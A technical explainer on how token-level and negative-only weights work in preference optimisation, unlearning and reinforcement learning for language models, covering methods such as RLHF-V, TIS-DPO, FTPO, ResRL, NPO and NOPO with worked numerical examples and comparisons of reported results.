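Five of the six remaining negative pushes are on harmless tokens. If each logit can move independently, a step of size 1 lowers the logit of "Sydney" by $c$ and the logit of a later token with probability $p$ by $c(1-p)$. If the five tokens after "Sydney" have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7, their logits fall by a total of $2.3c$, more than twice the fall for "Sydney". The logit of "Southeast" falls by $0.8c$ because the model gave it a probability of only 0.2.

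In a real network, the positive pushes after "Canberra" offset some of this if the network treats the two contexts similarly. The more it distinguishes them, the more it learns to avoid "in the southeast" after "Sydney", which could hurt its answer when a user asks where Sydney is.

### Heavier weights on corrected segments

Much of the work on finer weights concerns models that describe images, where an error is often confined to a few words. These models hallucinate, mentioning things the image does not show. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to correct only the hallucinated segments of a response. The corrected version is the chosen response and the original is the rejected one. They collected corrections for about 1,400 prompts. On average, a response had 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments.

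Their training method is DPO with a different score for each response. It multiplies the log-probabilities of the tokens in corrected segments by $\gamma$, which they set to 5:

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{\text{unchanged}}\log p(y_t) + \gamma\sum_{\text{corrected}}\log p(y_t)\Big], \qquad N = n_u + \gamma\, n_c$$

Here $n_u$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of unchanged and corrected tokens. In the example, $N$ is 7 + 5 = 12. The name of the city has 5/12 of the response's total weight instead of 1/8, and the five tokens after it share another 5/12. This reduces the weight on harmless words relative to the error but does not remove it. The weights on the shared opening still cancel here, but only because "Canberra" and "Sydney" have the same number of tokens. If the wrong segment had three tokens, $N$ would be 22 for the rejected response, and "It is" would have a small net positive weight.

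The heavier weight made little difference in the tests. On a benchmark of 146 questions, annotators found hallucinations in 74.7% of the original model's responses. Fine-tuning on visual questions, without any corrections, reduced this to 65.1%. Training on the same set of corrections reduced it to 57.5% with ordinary DPO and 55.5% with the full method, a difference of three responses. The model trained with ordinary DPO made fewer errors about numbers than the one trained with the full method, but more about positions.

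The corrections seem to matter more than the token weights. With 200 corrected pairs, Yu and colleagues matched the hallucination rate achieved with about ten times as many pairs that had only an overall ranking. Two independently written answers differ in wording, length and style as well as accuracy, whereas the answers in a corrected pair differ in little except the errors. Training on corrected pairs therefore focuses on the errors, which is much of what token weights are meant to achieve.

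Segment weights don't require pairs of responses. *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2023) describes a method that divides each response into preferred, dispreferred and neutral chunks. A DPO-style loss raises the probability of the preferred chunks, lowers that of the dispreferred ones and ignores the neutral ones. Yu and colleagues object that the method gives the model no correct alternative to a hallucinated chunk.

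### Contrasting only the phrases that differ

A phrase-level loss can give no weight to words that are the same in the correct and false descriptions. Sarkar, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in MLLMs via Data-Augmented Phrase-Level Alignment*, start from a correct description and replace some of its phrases with false ones. For example, "A young man in a white shirt" becomes "A young woman in a black dress". The loss compares "man" with "woman" and "white shirt" with "black dress", and skips "in a".

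Let $P_c$ be the probability of a correct phrase and $P_h$ that of its hallucinated counterpart, each computed as the product of its token probabilities in its own response. The loss for the phrase is $-\log\frac{P_c}{P_c+P_h}$, averaged over all the altered phrases in the response. Differentiating it gives every token of the two phrases a weight of

$$\pm\frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{P_h}{P_c+P_h}$$

where $N$ is now the number of phrase pairs. With probabilities of 0.237 for Canberra and 0.644 for Sydney, the weights are +0.73 and −0.73. They fall to 0.1 in size once Canberra is nine times as probable as Sydney. The words "in the southeast" have no weight at any point.

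Training with these weights can also change the model's predictions for other tokens, because all tokens share the model's parameters. The full loss therefore adds a penalty for moving away from a frozen reference model, calculated over every token in a set of reference answers. When Sarkar and colleagues made this penalty very small, the model diverged substantially from its starting point.

HALVA is LLaVA-v1.5, an open model that answers questions about images, fine-tuned on 21,500 examples. The table compares it with two other fine-tuned versions of the 7B model: HA-DPO, which uses preference optimisation on whole responses, and EOS. The first three columns come from AMBER, a hallucination benchmark, and the last from a general test of reading text in images.

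| Model | Hallucination rate in descriptions | Real objects mentioned (%) | Questions about the image (F1) | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 7B | 36.4 | 51.0 | 74.7 | 58.3 |
| HA-DPO | 30.9 | 49.8 | 78.1 | 56.7 |
| EOS | 22.7 | 49.1 | 75.6 | 55.2 |
| HALVA | 32.2 | 53.0 | 83.4 | 58.2 |

EOS and HA-DPO hallucinate less in descriptions, but they also mention fewer of the objects present and do worse on the general test. HALVA avoids both declines. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the phrase-level weights, because the three models had different training data and losses, and the penalty also protects HALVA's general ability. At 13B, HALVA's hallucination rate in descriptions barely changed, from 30.5 to 30.4, while its score on questions rose from 73.1 to 86.5. The training set included yes-or-no questions with the answer reversed in the hallucinated version, which may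 explain part of that gain.

### Estimating a weight for every token

Ordinary preference data do not mark which phrase in a response is faulty. *TIS-DPO* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) estimates a weight for each token by comparing two models, one tuned towards good responses and one towards bad ones. If the first model gives a token a much higher probability than the second does, the token probably contributes to a good response.

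They justify the weights with importance sampling, a method for estimating an average over one distribution using samples from another. Each sample counts in proportion to the ratio of its probabilities under the two distributions. Liu and colleagues imagine an ideal dataset in which all tokens of a chosen response have the same expected reward, and likewise for a rejected one, so that equal weights would be appropriate. They show that a token's probability in the ideal data is its probability in the real data divided by

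$$w = k\,e^{\mu r}$$

where $r$ is the token's reward and $k$ and $\mu$ are constants. A token drawn from the real data should therefore have its reward term divided by $w$.

The final loss nevertheless multiplies by $w$. The derivation divides the reward term but leaves the penalty for moving away from the reference model unchanged, which has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by $w$ at that token. Solving for the reward, as in the derivation of DPO, gives a term of $w\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for each token. In the resulting loss, a token has a weight of $+\beta w_t(1-\sigma(m))$ in the chosen response and $-\beta w_t(1-\sigma(m))$ in the rejected one, where $m$ is the weighted margin. (The loss also contains a correction term based on divergences from the reference model, which made little difference in tests.)

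The true rewards are unknown, so Liu and colleagues use

$$w_t = k\exp\!\Big(\mu\cdot\text{clamp}\Big(\log\frac{\pi^+(y_t)}{\pi^-(y_t)},\,-0.5,\,1.5\Big)\Big)$$

with $\pi^+$ the positive model, $\pi^-$ the negative one and $k = 1$. The clamp limits the effect of extreme estimates. They set $\mu$ to 1 for chosen responses and −1 for rejected ones. A token that is three times as likely under the positive model then has a $w_t$ of 3 in a chosen response and 0.33 in a rejected one. If it is ten times as likely under the negative model, the clamp applies, and the values are 0.61 and 1.65.

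These weights also affect the tokens before the two responses first differ. In a shared opening, the token that is three times as likely under the positive model would have a net weight proportional to 3 − 0.33, so its probability would rise, whereas DPO would leave it unchanged. The clamp also allows larger weights in chosen responses (up to 4.48) than in rejected ones (up to 1.65). Some of the benefit could therefore come from giving chosen responses more weight overall, which is already known to counter likelihood displacement.

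Liu and colleagues built the two models in three ways: by prompting one model to be harmless or harmful, by SFT on the chosen or rejected responses, and by DPO with normal or reversed labels. The table shows the percentage of responses that a safety classifier judged safe after training on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.4 | 81.2 |
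| Token weights from prompts | 75.9 | 80.1 |
| Token weights from SFT | 89.6 | 93.6 |
| Token weights from DPO | 96.7 | 98.7 |

The gains are large, but the best version requires two extra rounds of DPO before the final one. The paper's results on a second dataset, Anthropic-HH, need some caution because both base models have the same safety percentages, 81.4 for the SFT version and 92.6 for the DPO version, which suggests a copying error. Liu and colleagues also report that the chosen response's reward rises during training, whereas it falls under DPO. Their reward includes the token weights, so it could rise even while the response as a whole becomes less likely.

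Poor estimates of the weights can remove the benefit. Weights estimated by prompting gave almost no benefit on this dataset, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the responses coming from other sources. When the model wrote its own responses, weights estimated this way raised the share of safe responses from 49.8% with DPO to 68.3%.

Replacing the estimated weights for Llama 2 with equal ones gave 74.9% safe responses, about the same as DPO. Random weights gave only 21%, which suggests that wrong weights are much worse than equal ones, though the experiment may have tested wrong signs as well as wrong sizes. The estimated weights are always positive, but the paper describes the random weights as lying between the two clamp limits, −0.5 and 1.5. If the code did exactly that, a quarter of the random weights were negative and pushed their tokens in the wrong direction.

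### Training where an unwanted phrase begins

A developer who knows exactly which phrases to remove can train on a single token position. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) used this method to reduce phrases that language models overuse in fiction. For instance, the name "Elara" appeared about 85,000 times as often in stories by Gemma 3 12B as in human writing.

When the model writes a banned phrase, their software returns to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and samples again. Each correction also produces a training example, whose context is the text up to that point, such as "Once upon a time, Princess". The rejected token is the first token of "Elara", and the chosen tokens are several plausible alternatives, such as "Nadia" and "Freya". The example ends at the rejected token, so training cannot lower the probability of harmless words after it.

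The method, final token preference optimisation (FTPO), compares the logit of each chosen token $z_c$ with that of the rejected token $z_r$. With $\Delta_c = z_c - z_r$, the preference part of the loss is

$$\frac{\sum_c w_c\,\text{softplus}\big((m-\Delta_c)/\tau\big)}{\sum_c w_c}, \qquad w_c = \text{clamp}\Big(\frac{m-\Delta_c}{m},\,0,\,1\Big)$$

where $m$ is now a fixed target for the gap, $\tau$ controls how smoothly the push fades, and softplus is $\log(1+e^u)$, the same logistic curve as in DPO. An alternative that has reached the target has no weight.

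Suppose the target is 2, $\tau = 1$, and the logits of "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde" are −1, +1 and +2.5 relative to that of "Elara". The values of $w_c$ are then 1, 0.5 and 0. If training treats these weights as constants, one step of size 1 raises the logit of "Nadia" by 0.64 and that of "Freya" by 0.24, leaves that of "Isolde" unchanged, and lowers that of "Elara" by 0.88. Two further terms penalise changes from the reference model's logits. One lets the logits of the chosen and rejected tokens change by some amount without penalty, and the other keeps those of the rest of the vocabulary close to their starting values.

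Paech and colleagues compared this with DPO on Gemma 3 12B, using lists of 2,000 to 8,000 banned patterns.

| Measure | FTPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in banned patterns | 83–92% | 80–82% |
| Writing quality, scored by a language model | Within 1% of the original | 6–15 points lower |
| Variety of vocabulary (original model = 100) | 95–102 | 74–92 |

DPO trained on the same final-token pairs, so both methods put the negative weight in the same place and the difference must come from the loss. DPO raises only one alternative per example, keeps widening the gap after that alternative has overtaken the rejected token, and does not directly anchor the other logits. Locating the fault precisely is therefore not enough to prevent damage. The experiment does not show how much single-token training gains over training on whole responses, because it has no whole-response baseline.

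The first token of a banned phrase may also be unobjectionable on its own. Penalizing "voice barely above a whisper" would lower the probability of "voice". Training applies this penalty only in contexts where the model went on to write the whole phrase, but shared parameters could make "voice" less likely in other sentences about voices.

### Sparing useful tokens in failed answers

Reinforcement learning also often gives a whole response one weight, which causes the same problem. *Beyond Saying Less* (2026) makes this point about group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), because a hallucination may be only a small part of an otherwise faithful answer. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt and normalises their rewards within the group to get the advantages. If one of four answers to a maths problem is correct, its advantage is +1.73 and each of the three failed answers gets −0.58.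 Every token in a failed answer gets that negative advantage, including those in correct steps before the mistake.

These four advantages sum to zero, but GRPO also divides each answer's weight by its length. If all four answers are equally long, their updates to a shared opening cancel, as in DPO. If the correct answer is longer than the failed ones, the shared opening loses probability, and if it is shorter, the opening gains probability.

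Reasoning answers share steps more often than exact openings, and the same step can appear in different words at different positions. Because of this overlap, penalising the failed answers may keep the correct ones from becoming more likely. In *ResRL*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this lazy likelihood displacement, a term from Deng and colleagues' 2025 work on negative gradients in GRPO.

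To find the tokens responsible, Lin and colleagues look at the output layer $W$, which turns a hidden embedding $x$ into logits. The gradient $g$ for one token is the product of its error at the logits, $\delta$, and its embedding. For two tokens, the overlap between gradients is therefore

$$g_1\cdot g_2 = (\delta_1\cdot\delta_2)\,(x_1\cdot x_2)$$

A penalty on a token in a failed answer interferes most with a correct answer when both factors are large. ResRL compares hidden embeddings to set a weight for each token. The CHES score of Razin and colleagues also compares hidden embeddings, but it gives one number for a whole pair of responses.

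For every group of answers, it collects embeddings from the correct ones, normalises them and subtracts their mean. It then finds the 64 directions along which they vary most. Each token in a failed answer gets a residual, $R$, which is the squared length of the part of its embedding outside those directions, divided by the embedding's dimension. A low residual means that the token resembles something in the correct answers. The code rescales the residuals to a number $z$ between 0 and 1, using low and high quantiles so that outliers have little effect, and multiplies the token's advantage by

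$$\omega = \xi + (1-\xi)\,z$$

where $\xi$ is the smallest allowed multiplier. If $\xi$ is 0.2, a token with an advantage of −0.58 keeps all of it when $z = 1$, but only −0.12 when $z = 0$. Correct answers have their advantages multiplied by 0.1.

Lin and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on maths problems and averaged their accuracy over six benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem. The most informative baseline is a version of negative sample reinforcement (NSR) that puts most of the weight on failed answers but does not distinguish between their tokens.

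| Method | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.1 | 42.9 | 45.1 |
| GRPO | 35.9 | 53.1 | 56.2 |
| NSR | 47.5 | 52.1 | 61.9 |
| ResRL | 48.6 | 57.0 | 64.7 |

ResRL beats NSR by 1.1, 4.9 and 2.8 points. The paper's headline gain of 9.4% is the 4.9-point difference divided by NSR's score. At 1.7B, most of the improvement over GRPO comes from what ResRL and NSR have in common. The gains also vary across benchmarks. On the 2024 AIME, the 8B model scored 55.4 with NSR and 50.8 with ResRL. On CodeForces, a competitive programming site, ResRL raised the 4B model's rating to 1,470, compared with 1,341 for NSR and 1,268 for GRPO.

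The token weights are sensitive to how many directions the method keeps. With only 8 directions, some useful tokens fall outside them and receive too large a penalty. With 128 or more, the directions also cover many of the errors, so the residuals no longer separate good tokens from bad ones. In training, this produced oscillating updates and bursts of large gradients. Leaving the embeddings unnormalised sharply reduced accuracy and made training unstable.

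Another risk is that the first wrong token gets a smaller penalty than the text after it. In the paper's analysis, $x$ is the embedding from which the model predicts the next token, so it depends only on the text before that token. At the first mistake, that text is still correct, so the embedding may closely resemble those in the correct answers, which would reduce the wrong token's penalty.

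## Training only on bad outputs

ResRL still gives correct answers a small positive weight. Other methods drop the positive weight and train only on outputs the model should stop producing. This suits tasks where bad outputs are easy to identify and good ones are not, such as removing private information from a model or checking a program against a handful of tests.

### No lower bound and no target

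The simplest objective is to minimise $\log p(\text{bad})$, which puts a constant weight of −1 on the bad output. As the probability approaches 0, its logarithm falls towards minus infinity, so training can always reduce the loss further. The table shows repeated steps of size 1 on Sydney in the four-city model.

| Steps | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne | Perth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.644 | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.032 |
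| 1 | 0.513 | 0.341 | 0.108 | 0.038 |
| 3 | 0.142 | 0.701 | 0.121 | 0.036 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.941 | 0.042 | 0.011 |

Sydney's probability is close to zero after five steps, but a sixth would lower its logit by 0.99, nearly three times as much as the first. The decrease is $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so it grows as the token becomes less likely.

The objective specifies which answer to avoid but not which to give instead, so Canberra gains most here only because it started as the second most likely answer. If Canberra and Perth swapped starting probabilities, the same five steps would leave Perth at 0.941 and Canberra at 0.011, with the same loss.

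Both problems appear in machine unlearning, which tries to remove the effect of particular training data from a model. The ideal result is a model retrained from scratch without those data, but retraining is usually too expensive. A common shortcut is gradient ascent, which minimises the log-probability of the data to be forgotten. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested gradient ascent on TOFU, a benchmark of biographies of 200 invented authors. A model first learns about all 200 and is then trained to forget some of them.

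Gradient ascent improved forgetting only briefly. The model's performance on other tasks then dropped to zero, and its answers turned into gibberish. Zhang and colleagues call this catastrophic collapse. Their explanation is that each step can change the model's outputs as much as the one before, even after the model has forgotten the data, so the model drifts from its starting point in proportion to the number of steps.

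Many unlearning methods add a second loss to supply the missing target, for example by training the model to answer "I don't know" or to keep answering correctly about authors it isn't meant to forget. Another approach is to make the negative weight shrink during training.

### Unlikelihood training

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, replaced $\log p$ with

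$$\mathcal{L} = -\log(1-p)$$

This loss reaches its minimum of 0 when the bad token has probability 0. Its derivative with respect to $\log p$ is $p/(1-p)$, so the bad token has a weight of $-p/(1-p)$. Multiplying the derivative by $1-p$ gives $p$, the fall in the token's own logit.

In the four-city model, the weight is −1.81 on Sydney and −0.033 on Perth. One step on Sydney raises Canberra's probability from 0.237 to 0.434. One step on Perth lowers Canberra's probability only to 0.235, whereas the plain objective would lower it to 0.184. The loss avoids most of the squeezing effect because it gives outputs that are already unlikely a weight near zero.

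Welleck and colleagues wanted to stop language models from repeating themselves. When their model always wrote its most likely next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. In training, they lowered the probability of tokens that had already appeared in the passage, except for the correct next token at each position. In a second version, the model generated continuations and was penalised for the tokens in repeated phrases, which reduced repetition substantially in under 1,500 updates.

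They always combined these negative updates with ordinary training on human text. Suppose the correct word is Canberra, the word to avoid is Sydney, and the two losses have equal weight. One step then raises Canberra's logit by 1.19 and lowers Sydney's by 1.29. Melbourne's and Perth's logits rise slightly, although ordinary training alone would lower them. The logits of these other words rise whenever the word to avoid has a probability above 0.5.

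### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues obtained their own bounded loss by removing the chosen response from DPO. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

In negative preference optimization (NPO), the weight on the bad output is $-2\sigma(\beta a)$, where $a$ is the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The weight starts at −1, as in gradient ascent, and shrinks toward 0 as the output's probability falls below its probability under the reference model. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the weight stays at −1, so NPO becomes gradient ascent.

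The fading makes a large difference over a long run. Suppose a weight of −1 lowers the output's log-probability by 1 per step, and $\beta = 0.1$. After 100 steps, gradient ascent has lowered the log-probability by 100 and NPO by about 29. After 1,000 steps, gradient ascent has lowered it by 1,000 and NPO by about 53. This matches the theoretical result of Zhang and colleagues that NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. NPO never stops lowering the probability, because its loss is lowest only at a probability of 0.

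The next table shows how much a step of size 1 lowers the logit of a bad token. The NPO column uses $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that gives the token a probability of 0.644.

| Current probability | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.644 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 0.032 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.82 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.001 | 0.69 |

With this $\beta$, NPO's push on a single token fades slowly as the token becomes less likely. This $\beta$ suits whole responses better, because their log-probabilities can easily change by tens. NPO also weakens its push on an output only after training has made that output less likely. If the bad output is unlikely from the start, as Perth is, the first NPO step has the same side effects as gradient ascent. Unlikelihood training has the opposite weakness because it pushes hardest on tokens to which the model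 gives high probability, and in a long bad response many of those are ordinary grammar and punctuation.

In 2024, existing methods had trouble making a model forget even 10% of the fictional authors in the TOFU benchmark. Using negative preference optimization (NPO), Zhang and colleagues reported the first reasonable results for forgetting 50% or more. Their models also gave more readable answers than models trained with gradient ascent. The best results came from combining NPO with ordinary training on the remaining authors, so a positive weight was still useful.

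NPO doesn't specify a target either, but its updates may still move the model consistently in one direction. Wang and colleagues tested this on two small Llama 3.2 models that were being trained to forget 5% of the authors. At every earlier checkpoint they examined, the updates made the final model's answers to held-out questions more likely. This is good evidence that the updates have a stable implicit target, but it doesn't show that the target is a good one. The finding also doesn't extend simply to methods that use both positive and negative weights. In PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning method) and GRPO, the negative updates offset the positive ones and showed no stable target of their own.

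### Learning maths from wrong answers

Reinforcement learning provides a cleaner test of negative weights, because a checker can label every sampled answer correct or incorrect. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained models on either only the correct answers, with a reward of +1, or only the incorrect ones, with a reward of −1.

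The experiments trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset. Each batch contained 1,024 problems, with eight sampled answers per problem. The correct-only and incorrect-only runs each discarded the rest of the answers, so they learned from fewer samples than GRPO or PPO did.

The main measure was pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. To reduce random variation, Zhu and colleagues drew $n$ answers per problem, counted the number correct, $c$, and averaged

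$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

over the problems. For the 7B model, $n$ was 256. The table gives its results on the MATH test set.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 83.7 | 91.6 | 95.2 | 96.9 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 81.6 | 86.2 | 89.3 | 91.2 |
| Incorrect answers only | 75.7 | 86.9 | 92.4 | 95.3 | 96.9 |
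| GRPO | 76.3 | 85.6 | 90.6 | 93.6 | 95.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 86.7 | 91.7 | 94.7 | 96.3 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6 | 87.1 | 92.4 | 95.3 | 96.7 |

Incorrect-only training raised pass@1 by 12.5 points, almost as much as GRPO, without giving correct answers a positive weight. It also kept pass@256 at the base model's level, while correct-only training lowered it by 5.7 points. Consistent with this, the entropy of the model's outputs stayed close to the base model's with incorrect-only training, fell quickly with correct-only training, and ended in between with GRPO and PPO.

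The last row shows a compromise that Zhu and colleagues propose. REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method, weights each sampled output by its reward. Their variant multiplies positive rewards by 0.1 and leaves negative ones unchanged. On MATH, it matched the best pass@1 and was 0.2 points below the best pass@256.

The results on harder problems are similar but less certain. On AIME 2025, pass@1 rose from 6.1 to 10.0 with incorrect-only training and to 11.6 with correct-only training. At pass@256, the base model scored 46.7, correct-only training 43.3, incorrect-only training 53.3, GRPO 50.0 and Weighted-REINFORCE 56.7. The test has only 30 problems, so the pass@256 gap between the base model and incorrect-only training is two problems.

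Zhu and colleagues also report that training only on incorrect outputs makes the model noticeably worse if it continues for hundreds of steps. Weighted-REINFORCE didn't have this problem, which suggests even a small positive weight helps keep training stable.

### Why the two halves gave different results

The probabilities of a problem's correct and incorrect answers sum to 1, so maximising the total probability of the correct answers is the same as minimising the total probability of the incorrect ones. With unlimited samples and weights of +1 for correct answers and −1 for incorrect ones, training on either group alone would give the same gradient. The differences that Zhu and colleagues found must come from how real training approximates that gradient, with eight samples per problem, several updates per batch and clipping.

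Limited sampling alone can explain the loss of diversity. Suppose a model gives one of two correct answers, "Canberra." and "It's Canberra.", with probability 0.5 each. Correct-only training can't improve accuracy here, but it still raises the probability of whichever answer is sampled. If the first sample is "Canberra.", one step of size 1 raises its probability to 0.73, so the next sample will probably be the same. After many steps, one phrasing usually dominates. Incorrect-only training leaves both phrasings at 0.5 because there are no wrong answers to push down.

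Zhu and colleagues similarly argue that training lowers the logit of a token in a wrong answer in proportion to $\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the token's probability. The decrease is small for tokens the model is nearly certain of, which protects basic grammar, and updates stop once the model stops making mistakes. However, as in other on-policy training, the factor $\pi$ holds only on average, because their loss divides by the probability with which the model sampled the token.

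### Why good answers must already be likely

With a weight of −1 on every sampled wrong answer, the average update raises Canberra's logit by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is Canberra's current probability. At the current $p$ of 0.237, the average rise is 0.181. If $p$ were 0.001, the average rise would be only 0.001, while each wrong sample could still move other logits by almost 1, so nearly all the movement would be noise.

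A model choosing among four cities could eventually arrive at Canberra by elimination, because training would lower the probability of each wrong city it tried. A maths problem has too many possible wrong solutions to eliminate one by one.

The models that Zhu and colleagues trained could already solve most MATH problems before this training. The 7B model solved 63.2% of them on a single attempt and 96.9% within 256 attempts. Qwen3-4B is an even clearer case, because it already scored 94.5 at pass@1 in its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. Zhu and colleagues trained it with this mode turned off. Incorrect-only training reached 94.0 and GRPO 93.9, so both mostly recovered an ability the model already had. Correct-only training failed to recover it and made pass@k on MATH significantly worse.

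A complete solution can be rare even if every step in it is likely. If a solution has ten steps and the model takes the right one with probability 0.5 each time, the probability of the whole solution is about 1 in 1,000. If negative weights reduced the probability of a wrong choice to 0.1 at each step, the probability of the whole solution would rise to about 35%. Negative weights can therefore make a rare solution common, provided the right choice is already among the most probable at each step.

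### Results on other kinds of model

Tang, Zhan and colleagues repeated the comparison on three kinds of model in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025). Their baseline was DAPO, a variant of GRPO that trains on both correct and incorrect answers.

| Model | Correct answers only | Incorrect answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, specialised in maths | Improved, but less than with both | Improved, but less than with both |
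| Qwen3 8B Base, general pretrained model | Dropped sharply, then recovered by guessing answers without reasoning | Fluctuated without steady progress and ended in garbled text |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, trained to copy a stronger reasoning model | Reasoning got worse | Reasoning got worse |

Only the maths model, the same kind that Zhu and colleagues used, improved when trained on incorrect answers alone, and its pass@32 was still no better than DAPO's. Tang and colleagues attribute the garbled text to training that keeps moving probability away from likely tokens, which eventually makes irrelevant ones more common. In the earlier experiments on SmolLM3, negative weights on likely tokens also eventually produced random text.

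These failures suggest that having good answers available is necessary but not sufficient. Qwen3 8B Base is a capable model, so it probably did not collapse for lack of good answers. Long training without any positive weight may be enough to cause collapse.

Some of the advantages carried over. Incorrect-only training kept entropy higher and produced longer answers. It also did better on validation problems than correct-only training, although its reward on the training problems was lower.

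Tang and colleagues also counted the short word sequences in the model's answers that had never appeared earlier in training. Training only on incorrect answers produced the most new sequences, and training only on correct answers produced the fewest. They interpret this as discovery of new reasoning, but garbled text would also count as new. When they varied the two weights on the maths model, they got the best validation results by weighting correct answers half as much as incorrect ones.

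### Checkers that can only reject

Learning from rejections has a clearer advantage when approvals are unreliable. A program that fails a test is certainly wrong, but one that passes two or three tests may still contain a bug. Giving approved answers a positive weight would therefore also reinforce wrong answers that happen to pass. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this situation.

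NOPO applies the NPO loss to rejected answers and gives approved answers no weight of their own. It samples 16 answers per problem and multiplies the weight on each rejected answer by the share of the 16 that the checker approved. If the checker approves four, each of the 12 rejected answers starts with a weight of −0.25, for a total of −3. If it approves 12, each of the four rejected answers starts with −0.75, also for a total of −3. If it approves none, the total is 0, whereas plain NPO would start with a total of −16, the largest negative total it can give.

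Ignoring problems on which every answer failed makes sense if this training works only when good answers are already likely, because those samples contain no evidence that the model has a better answer to move towards. The weight is also related to standard reinforcement learning. If approved answers get a reward of 1 and rejected answers get 0, a rejected answer's reward minus the group's average equals minus the approved share. At the start of training, NOPO therefore applies only the negative half of the standard reinforcement learning update.

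The table shows results for Qwen3-4B. The middle columns describe the checkers before training, and the last four show pass@16, measured with complete tests or known answers.

| Benchmark | Checker | Approved answers that were wrong | Wrong answers that it rejected | Base | GRPO | Weighted-REINFORCE | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | A few public tests | 20.7% | 91.3% | 41.2 | 43.8 | 47.6 | 50.5 |
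| LiveCodeBench | A few public tests | 24.0% | 89.2% | 34.4 | 36.2 | 38.5 | 39.6 |
| TACO | Public tests | 64.5% | 87.9% | 13.6 | 15.9 | 18.6 | 19.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Format and range checks | 73.0% | 34.8% | 71.3 | 74.4 | 75.0 | 79.4 |
| OlympiadBench | The model itself | 46.3% | 12.5% | 73.8 | 74.4 | 73.7 | 75.3 |

NOPO gained least on OlympiadBench, where the checker caught only one wrong answer in eight. For Qwen3-8B, the checker caught an even smaller share, and GRPO scored slightly higher than NOPO. A checker that rarely rejects answers gives the model little to learn from, even if its rejections are reliable.

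The choice of pass@16 favours NOPO. On CodeContests, GRPO scored 37.2 at pass@1, compared with 26.9 for NOPO and 25.0 for the base model. On LiveCodeBench, NOPO's pass@1 was slightly below the base model's. At pass@512 on CodeContests, NOPO scored 67.0, compared with 51.1 for the base model and 48.5 for GRPO. GRPO would therefore be better for someone who needs a single answer, and NOPO for someone who can generate hundreds of programs and test them all.

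With 512 attempts per problem, the NOPO-trained model solved 120 of the 122 CodeContests problems that the base model had solved, and 40 more. Xu and colleagues see this as a real expansion of what the model can do. The base model might have solved some of the 40 with more attempts, so the result is also consistent with NOPO making rare solutions more common.

The main experiments trained and tested models on the same problems, although the models never saw the true labels. The tests on other benchmarks are therefore more convincing. After training on TACO, average pass@16 on three unseen coding benchmarks rose from the base model's 32.8 to 38.7 with plain incorrect-only training, 38.5 with NPO and 41.4 with NOPO. Plain incorrect-only training thus accounts for about two thirds of NOPO's gain, and weighting by the approved share accounts for most of the rest.

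NOPO hasn't solved the problem of long runs. Xu and colleagues trained for at most 150 steps and warn that entropy can grow out of control in all methods dominated by negative weights. When this happened in their runs, they evaluated the last checkpoint saved beforehand.

### Negative examples without a checker

*Negative Self-Distillation* (Pei, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trains a model without a checker. The model answers a maths problem, then writes an instruction that would encourage flawed reasoning on that problem, such as to act as a careless reasoner. A frozen copy of the model computes the probability of each token in the answer with and without the instruction. If the instruction raises a token's probability, training makes the model less likely to produce that token.

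Let $G$ be the increase in probability, or 0 if the probability doesn't rise. The negative part of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = G\cdot\sigma\big(-\log(1-\pi)\big) = \frac{G}{2-\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the token's current probability. This is the unlikelihood loss inside a sigmoid, multiplied by $G$. The sigmoid removes the strong push on confident tokens. At a probability of 0.99, unlikelihood training lowers the token's logit by 0.99, while this version lowers it by less than 0.01, even if $G$ were 1.

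The method also gives every sampled token a small positive weight, equal to 0.01 times the token's probability under the frozen copy. This weight comes from the gradient of a second term, which keeps the model close to the copy. Without this term, training on Qwen3-4B collapsed partway through.

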